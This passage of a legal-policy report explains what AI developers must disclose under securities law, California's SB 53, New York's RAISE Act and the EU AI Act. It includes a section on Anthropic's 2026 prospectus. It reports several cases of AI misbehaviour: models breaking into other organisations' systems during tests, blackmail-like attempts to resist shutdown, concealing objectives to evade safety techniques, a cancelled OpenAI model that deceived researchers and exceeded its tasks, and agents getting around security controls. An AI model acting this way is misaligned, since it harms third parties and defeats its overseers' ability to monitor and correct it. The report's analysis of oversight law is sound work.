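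**Risk factors (Item 105).** The company explains the material risks of buying its shares. If the explanation is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

Item 303 requires a company to discuss known trends and uncertainties that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on its revenue or income. Moab's complaint concerned this item. Internal tests are most likely to matter under this item, since a safety problem that will probably delay an important product could reduce sales.

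A risk factor can become a half-truth if the company describes an event as a possibility after it has happened. In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its legal and policy staff warned executives in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators. In April its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, even though Google had already fixed the flaw, and in 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million. An AI company would face a similar problem if it warned that its models "could" break into other people's computers when they already had.

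These items require management's account of the business, which a company can often give in a few sentences. They don't require it to publish its product roadmap or raw test results. Securities law does sometimes require technical evidence. For example, a mining company must file a qualified expert's summary of the studies behind its estimates for each important mine. The SEC could in principle require AI companies to file a comparable report on their models, but it has no such rule.

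Companies must also file certain important contracts, including those on which the business substantially depends. They may redact, without asking permission, terms that are not material and that they normally treat as confidential, as long as they mark the redactions. SEC staff can demand the unredacted copy. The public version of a contract for computing power might therefore show how long it lasts but not the price per chip.

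### After the company is listed

A listed company files annual and interim reports that contain much of the same kind of information as the prospectus. Between these reports, it must disclose certain events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. These events include signing or ending a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, replacing the auditor, and the departure of a director or top executive. They do not include failing a safety test, delaying a product or abandoning a model, although a company can use the form to report such things voluntarily.

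Since 2023 the list has also included material cybersecurity incidents. These are unauthorised events that endanger the company's systems or the information on them, so an AI agent that disabled its employer's security controls might cause one. If the agent broke into someone else's computer and left the company's systems unharmed, the definition would fit badly. The four days begin when the company decides the incident is material, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision.

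Nasdaq has a broader rule that requires the companies it lists to promptly announce material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the value of their shares, except in unusual circumstances. A company may wait if it can keep the information confidential and an announcement would interfere with its business aims. Nasdaq can suspend trading in a company's shares or delist it for breaking the rule, but investors generally can't sue over it, so a violation is less risky for a company than misleading someone who buys its shares.

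A listed company also can't give some investors material information before others. Under Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, a company that gives such information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, must publish it at the same time. If an executive discloses it by accident, the company must publish it promptly. The rule exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential, so an AI company can show a failed test to an outside evaluator under such an agreement without publishing the result. Employees who know about the test must not trade on that information.

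Companies are freer to publish forecasts once they have listed. A 1995 law protects forward-looking statements, such as "we expect to release the model in March", from private lawsuits if the company labels them as forecasts and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove the speaker knew they were false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, perhaps because buyers know least about a company that has never filed public reports. Courts may still find that specific warnings stopped a forecast from misleading anyone, but a company selling shares to the public for the first time has good reason to leave its roadmap out of the prospectus.

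### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, ran to about 300 pages. Chakravorti puts it at 240,000 words, about 30% of them on risk. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the prospectus's 69,800 words of risk factors with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's first offering.

Some of those words describe things Anthropic's models had already done. Mills reports that four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also disclosed that AI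 models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". The company added that misbehaviour by models it uses internally could undermine its safety research, since they do a growing share of that work.

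ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". This wording avoids Alphabet's mistake because it discloses that the risk has already become real. But a reader who doubted Anthropic's explanation of the break-ins would need the test records to check it, and the securities rules do not require the company to file them.

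An amendment a week later added the conclusion of some internal forecasts to the risk factors, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic said its estimates and expectations for future models indicated that it might "imminently" meet its safety framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Few outsiders could have known this from public information. A prospectus can give investors this kind of summary without publishing the underlying measurements.

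The accounts in the first version of Anthropic's S-1 stopped in June, and some critics thought this hid bad financial news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that the company could not have prepared full third-quarter accounts in 26 days and predicted that they would appear in the next amendment. That amendment, filed on 2 November, included them and showed an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Investors had these figures more than two weeks before the company set its share price, so delay explains the omission better than concealment does.

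Mowshowitz also complained that the filing mentions the risk to human survival only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays it down so that Anthropic will sound like a normal company. Mills and Nolan, by contrast, describe the same risk factors as the most extreme in any such filing. The passage that ABC News quotes partly supports Mowshowitz. In it, Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but doesn't say how likely it considers that outcome. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

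Chakravorti objects that the filing covers how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders but not how it could harm everyone else. In his reading, it mentions excessive reliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing skills. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" for such harms. He is criticizing the law more than Anthropic's compliance with it, because a prospectus only has to describe harm to outsiders if that harm could affect the investment, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

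Despite the warnings, Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price, set on 18 November, valued the company at $1.5 trillion and was above the $70 to $78 range Anthropic had estimated the day before. The shares opened on Nasdaq at $111.50 on 19 November, their first day of trading, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic now has the duties of a listed company, and buyers in the offering can sue under Section 11 if the prospectus left out something it should have included.

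### If a company cancels a model

OpenAI faced a real version of the decision in the $200 billion example. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026).

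OpenAI was privately held, and securities law does not require a private company to announce such a decision publicly. The company in the example could also stay silent on all four dates if it were private and not selling shares. If it were raising money on 10 September with a presentation that promised the model in October, it would have to correct the presentation before investors committed money, because it knew by then that the repairs had failed. An employee who knew about the failed repairs and sold shares to an outside buyer without mentioning them could also face a fraud claim. Some investors and customers might have contracts that entitle them to notice.

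Now suppose the company is selling shares to the public for the first time and sets the share price on 15 September. If the prospectus says that the model is nearly ready, the company must amend it and give buyers the new information before they commit. It might write that tests have found serious safety problems in its next model, that attempts to fix them have failed so far, and that it may cancel the release. Leaving the model out of the prospectus would also be risky, because an 80% chance of losing a product that supports a tenth of the company's value is probably a known uncertainty under Item 303, and Section 11 covers the omission of required information.

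What the company must disclose depends heavily on when it sells its shares. If it had sold them on 5 August, with one bad test and a 5% chance of cancelling, an honest general warning that models sometimes fail safety tests and miss their release dates might have been enough. Courts judge a registration statement by the facts at the time it took effect, so the decision to cancel seven weeks later would not make it false.

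No Form 8-K item covers a listed company's cancellation. If the company files quarterly reports, its report for the quarter ending 30 September would be due about 40 days later, in early November, and would have to discuss any material effect on future income. Under Nasdaq's rule, the company should probably announce the cancellation soon after 25 September, because it has decided by then and has fewer business reasons to wait. If executives had publicly promised the model for October, they would be wise to correct that at once. Courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when it was made, but repeating the promise after 10 September would clearly be dangerous.

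A leak can shorten all of these timetables. If a newspaper reports the failed tests, a company with no duty to speak can usually answer "no comment", which the Court in *Basic* treated much like silence. It can't falsely deny the report, because a false denial was Basic's mistake. The company may confirm the news because customers and staff ask about it, and if it is listed, its exchange may also contact it.

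Securities law would not make the company publish the test questions, the model's answers or its failure rate in any of these cases. It would usually be enough for the company to explain in one sentence that it cancelled the model after internal safety tests, provided it did not understate the problem. AI laws may separately require the company to submit a report to the government.

EU law starts from the opposite default. The Market Abuse Regulation requires listed companies to publish inside information as soon as possible if it is precise and likely to affect the share price significantly. A company may delay if it has a legitimate reason, can keep the information confidential and has not told the public anything that conflicts with it. In *Geltl v. Daimler* (2012), a case about the planned departure of the company's chief executive, the EU's highest court also rejected the American way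 of judging future events. A future event counts only if it has a realistic prospect of happening, however large its possible effect on the share price. Since June 2026, companies no longer have to announce the intermediate steps of a drawn-out process. A company listed in the EU could therefore probably keep the August tests private while it worked on the model. It would have to announce a price-sensitive cancellation promptly on 25 September unless it qualified for a delay, but it would not have to publish the tests.

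### What shareholders can demand to see

Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated, gives shareholders in both private and listed companies a right to inspect some company records. The shareholder needs a proper purpose, such as investigating possible misconduct, and must offer some credible evidence of that misconduct.

Board records can help shareholders who accuse directors of ignoring a serious danger. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell, a Texas company, killed three people in 2015, a shareholder used the right to obtain board records, which contained no sign that the board regularly discussed food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a lawsuit against the directors proceed, partly because of that gap. An AI company's minutes could matter in the same way if they showed that the board never discussed model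 safety.

Amendments in March 2025 narrowed the right, which shareholders had sometimes used to get court orders for the release of executives' emails. The law now defines a company's "books and records" as a list of formal documents, including the charter, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to the board in connection with its actions, and annual financial statements for the past three years. Shareholders must describe the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the company can require them to keep the records confidential. A court can order the release of other specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential.

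Raw test results and engineers' messages are not on the list. A risk report might be, depending on why the board received it. If Anthropic's board had to approve a report, the report would seem to count as material connected with a board action. If executives made the decision and only told the board about it, the company could argue that the board took no action, so the report is not on the list. A company that leaves more decisions to its executives may therefore have fewer documents to show its shareholders.

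An ordinary Anthropic shareholder who finds a problem can sell their shares or sue, but has limited power to correct it by voting. According to the company's amended filing, a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the directors.

### The public benefit statement

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which must balance their shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people their conduct affects. Delaware requires such a company to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has done this. The statement must include the objectives and standards the board chose, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The company doesn't have to publish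 the statement or have an outsider check it unless its own charter or bylaws require it.

Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum by publishing its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) and promising a new one every year. The report covers five aims, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort more than results. The report's foreword includes some results, such as more than 33,000 serious software flaws that security workers found with Claude. But Anthropic chose which results to feature, and shareholders can learn little from a list of benefits about how the company weighed a safety problem against a profitable release.

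Outsiders will find it hard to judge that balance. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that experts say the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told the AP that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

Shareholders who think the directors have failed to balance these interests can sue only if together they own enough shares. In a private company they need 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's offering price would have been worth about $30 billion. In a listed company they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less, which at that price would have been about 24,000 shares. Listing has made such a lawsuit much easier to start, but winning one would still be difficult. Delaware protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal conflict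 of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

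## What must AI developers publish, and what do they report only to governments?

Securities law covers an AI company's tests only when they matter to investors. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws about the tests themselves. Each requires the largest developers to publish some documents about the dangers of their models and to send others to officials, who must usually keep them confidential.

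California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

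Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two state laws.

### Which developers fall under each law

California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, at which it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and so needs extra precautions. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would cross the EU's threshold at about 170 billion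 parameters and California's at about 1.7 trillion.

Most of California's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a few basic facts about each model and report serious incidents. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without facing its fines.

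Business groups objected that the revenue test misses small companies with dangerous models, and gave China's DeepSeek as an example. Bommasani and colleagues had already cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, and its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invites the public to suggest some.

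The main duties of a large developer are as follows.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force for general-purpose models; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Two tiers of developer, as in California | General-purpose models sold in the EU; extra duties from 10²⁵ operations |
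| Public | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments at release | Safety framework; release reports | Summary of training data; summaries of framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Authority only | Summaries of internal-use assessments; incident reports | Summaries of internal-use assessments; incident reports; disclosure filings | Full framework and model report; technical documents on request; incident reports |
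| Deadlines | Internal use: every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Incidents: 72 hours | Model report: around release. Incidents: 2 to 15 days, by type |
| Permitted redactions in public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Similar grounds | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
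| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ greatly in size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that has just crossed California's revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. In the EU, a company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

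### What California makes public

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, its use of outside testers, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

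When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

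The law doesn't specify which tests to run or how much detail a summary needs, so the items that Reed and colleagues could not find in any of three system cards, such as sample questions, remain optional. A developer that redacts a document must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

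SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Rule 10b-5 would apply to a half-truth about a biological weapons evaluation only if it misled people buying or selling securities. Under SB 53, the state could act even if nobody had invested, unless the developer's statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, so a misled customer would have to sue under another law.

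A large developer must also follow its own framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to. This gives published promises some force, but also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

The law doesn't require a release report for a model that stays inside the company, because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. The developer's public framework must describe in general terms how it manages the risks of internal use. The developer sends a summary of its assessments of those risks to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

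### How internal-use assessments left public view

California legislators at first intended these assessments to be public. The July 2025 draft required large developers to publish on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Developers could choose the schedule but had to state it in days in their published safety protocols. They could also redact trade secrets and security details.

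Amendments of 5 September removed that duty, so the bill required only a summary, submitted only to the Office of Emergency Services. The second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists this change among several made "to address opposition concerns". The committee heard the bill six days after the amendments and noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

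The same round of amendments dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Some requirements for the release reports were also cut between July and September. The July draft would have required a developer that released a model posing a catastrophic risk to explain why it did so, how it reached the decision, and the limits of its tests. Developers would also have had to disclose how much access outside testers had before release and what the testers could not tell the public or the government. The final law's only requirement about outside testers is that developers disclose the "extent" of their involvement.

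The committee still called the internal-use summaries particularly valuable because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. Yet the office has no stated duty to review them, though it must review each incident report from a developer. It may also send incident reports to the Legislature and the federal government, and must include them in an annual report, but neither provision mentions the summaries. The law also does not expressly let the office demand the full assessment behind a summary.

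The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected after the assessments were moved out of public view. They told the committee that reporting every three months was unnecessary and that criminals or foreign governments might steal the state's copies.

### When something goes wrong

SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law lets developers amend a report later, which addresses the business groups' argument that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. Members of the public can also report incidents, through a portal that Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides.

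Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

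Developers must report the fourth kind of incident even if no one is harmed, a duty that the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* calls a world first. Its example is a model that lies during routine testing about how well its controls against helping with biological weapons are working. The developer must report the lie if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

The other three definitions are narrow. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody got hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. The July draft treated any unauthorised access to the weights as an incident. Similarly, the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and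 fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus are among the recent borderline cases under California's definition of a reportable incident. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes another, in which hundreds of AI agents worked together, got around security controls and compromised a third party's infrastructure. A developer doesn't have to report a break-in to someone else's computers if nobody is injured and the damage is far below $1 billion, unless a model also deceived the developer about the company's controls and materially increased catastrophic risk.

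In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to carry out SB 53, Ziosi (2026) says California will need to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Ziosi expects break-ins of this kind to become more frequent and more consequential.

The public will learn about reported incidents mainly through an annual summary, which the Office of Emergency Services must send to the Legislature and the Governor from January 2027. The summary may contain only anonymised and aggregated information. If developers reported four incidents in 2026, one of them during internal use, it could include those numbers, and perhaps the types of incident, but not the companies or models. Anonymity may be hard to protect because only a handful of companies are large enough to report, so the office may have to leave out details that would make the numbers useful. A summary that showed no incidents would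 be hard to interpret, because the definition of an incident excludes so much.

### Europe collects more and publishes less

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act gives few details on how to do this, and the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

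A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office its full safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. Each report must justify the decision to release the model and describe the tests behind that decision. The signatory must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It needs to publish summaries of the framework and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

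While California's bill awaited the governor's signature, Wiener's office said that the EU's disclosures go privately to a government agency, while California's are less detailed but public. For companies' internal use of their models, however, California has the disadvantages of both systems, because it requires only a summary and keeps it confidential.

The EU's rules have a similar gap. A developer's duties generally begin when it puts a model on the market. The Act's introduction says these duties should not cover a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights in the EU. A company that kept its best model for its own research might therefore not have to report on it to the Commission, although the report on a later model could mention that the earlier one had helped to build it.

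### What keeps a regulator's copy confidential

Journalists can often use public-records laws to obtain documents that companies send to governments. But SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so the state doesn't have to release even a redacted copy. Only officials with a specific need to know may see reports on internal use. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits, and the Legislature found that the reports could contain information that would threaten public safety if released.

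The exemption protects only the state's copy. The patient suing over the AI agent that deleted medical records could still use discovery to demand the company's copy of an assessment. If California forwards an incident report to the federal government, federal law would determine whether a journalist could get that copy.

Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. From 1974, courts generally asked whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too.

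This makes it easier to keep AI test results secret. Suppose a company gives a federal institute an unpublished red-team report in return for a promise of confidentiality. The institute can withhold the report under Exemption 4 without showing that a competitor could profit from it, so an embarrassing result can qualify as easily as a valuable method. A 2016 amendment to FOIA may restore some of the old protection for the public, because agencies that withhold a record must reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. Lower courts have disagreed about how much this requirement adds.

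New York's records law has a general exemption for trade secrets and for information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential business information, trade secrets and source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

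An EU citizen can still request documents from the Commission under a separate regulation. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. In 2019 an EU court relied on that exception to annul the food safety authority's refusal to release unpublished studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. But the court applied a rule that presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment, and no similar presumption exists for AI.

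### Should only the regulator know?

A company can tell a regulator in confidence more than it could safely publish. For example, a developer could explain exactly how a model had avoided its monitoring, which could help attackers if made public, or disclose plans that a competitor would copy. An official who receives such reports from several companies may also notice a common problem that no single company could see.

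Both sides of the debate over SB 53 quoted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The business groups cited its advice that developers should disclose concrete vulnerabilities carefully, and warn whoever can fix them before telling anyone else. But in the same passage Bommasani and colleagues write that developers can publish general details about risks "without undermining security", especially risks that researchers have already demonstrated in other models. The passage supports redaction and delay, but not keeping an entire summary confidential.

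The report also drew on the history of the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. It concluded that governments need ways to make companies' internal risk assessments visible to "policymakers and external experts". A regulator may not recognise the faults in a weak assessment, but outside specialists could find them if they had the document.

Officials also have fewer people and may have other priorities. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, must also prepare for earthquakes and wildfires. If it finds a problem in an internal-use summary, customers and investors won't hear about it, so the company faces no commercial pressure to fix it. Buyers can't tell a company with a reassuring confidential summary from one with an alarming summary, so the economic argument that suspicion makes companies publish doesn't apply here.

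The business groups' fear of theft is a better argument for sending less detail to the state than for hiding everything from the public, since a thief gains little from a summary that is already public. Anthropic's published risk reports, which can cover internal models as well as released ones, suggest that some disclosure is workable. California could have required a redacted public summary of internal use and a fuller confidential one, roughly as Charnock and colleagues propose. The law's existing redaction rules would have needed little change to allow this.

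Anthropic supported SB 53. It told the committee that without a legal duty, developers of increasingly powerful models might have growing incentives to disclose less in order to compete. The law requires all large developers to publish some information, so meeting that minimum doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. A developer that discloses more than the minimum still takes on that disadvantage alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient", since a company can describe a danger accurately without reducing it.

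### Can a company refuse to disclose?

Companies have challenged American disclosure laws as takings of their trade secrets and as forced speech. The leading AI case concerns a different California statute, AB 2013, which also took effect in January 2026. The statute requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data covering at least twelve topics.

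Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law on 29 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's complaint that the law was a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fifth, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. It also invoked the Fourteenth, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

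On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while xAI's case against it continued. He found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win on free speech or any other constitutional ground (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The ruling was preliminary, and xAI could still win with better evidence.

In May, xAI asked a federal appeals court to overturn the decision, calling it "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The Knight Institute filed a brief in July defending the law on the ground that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). CAIDP, which also supports the law, expected a ruling later in the year and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, in *Training Data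 Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). Their efforts to comply weaken the claim that no developer could compete after publishing such a summary, though some may have more to lose than others.

Such a challenge has succeeded before. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. In 2002, a federal appeals court held that this was an unconstitutional taking of trade secrets. A similar claim by Monsanto failed for the data it submitted under newer disclosure rules, partly because the company got permission to sell pesticides in return. SB 53 is less exposed to such a challenge than AB 2013 or the Massachusetts law, because it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

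It may be weaker on free speech grounds. The Supreme Court ruled in *Zauderer* (1985) that a state can require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if this reasonably serves the state's interests and isn't too burdensome. A list of datasets fits that description fairly well, but a judgment about how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe may not.

The appeals court hearing xAI's case has been sceptical of laws requiring such judgments. In 2024 it held that California probably could not make online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children, even though the reports were confidential and went to the state only on request. In another case that year, it blocked a requirement that social media companies explain how they define hate speech and misinformation.

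A court could distinguish SB 53 from those laws because it mainly requires a developer to summarise assessments made under its own framework, and because it concerns deaths and large-scale damage more than lawful speech. But the law also requires the framework, so a developer could argue that California has forced it to form opinions as well as publish them. The same argument would apply to the confidential summaries of internal use.

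### Enforcement and federal attempts to override the states

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If a court accepted that explanation, the ambiguity would protect the company from a fine.

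California doesn't appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53, and the European Commission doesn't appear to have fined any developer under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. California's Attorney General may be investigating in private, so the absence of fines doesn't show that every developer has complied. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The office can't enforce the act before January.

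A 2025 federal budget bill included a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so California's law remains in force unless Congress or a court overrides it.

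Members of both parties in Congress have circulated a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would override for three years state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. It would probably cover SB 53, which provides that it doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Newsweek notes that nobody has formally introduced the bill, and a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

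California's legislators, by contrast, introduced several bills on 7 December 2026 that would extend state regulation. One of them, AB 1, would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place", according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. Another, SB 27, would add transparency duties for leading developers and limit the computing power that companies can use for some work, according to White (2026) in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. If Congress passed the federal draft as written, it could block parts of these bills as well as the existing law. Developers would still have to send their reports to the European Commission, which would keep most of them confidential.

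## What have AI companies promised to publish beyond what the law requires?

Before California's law took effect in January 2026, no American statute made AI developers publish their safety tests. Most of what outsiders learned came from disclosures that companies had promised to governments or in their own policies. Those promises still matter for anything the law doesn't require, such as detailed test results. Many are narrower than they sound, because the company agreed only to publish a summary or report to officials, or said only that it intended to publish the results.

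### Promises made to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Fifteen had joined by the end of the year, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The companies agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, main limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and red-teaming results.

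This promise covered actual results, but companies could leave out tests for dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the best on the market in mid-2023, such as GPT-4, and set no deadline for the reports.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to be open about how they implemented them, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They agreed to share more detail with trusted bodies, such as their own governments, where appropriate. Each company decides what is disproportionate, and it can keep its promise without publishing any particular test result.

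Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies published the frontier safety frameworks they had promised. They name six others that promised frameworks but did not publish them, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI.

### The White House Accord

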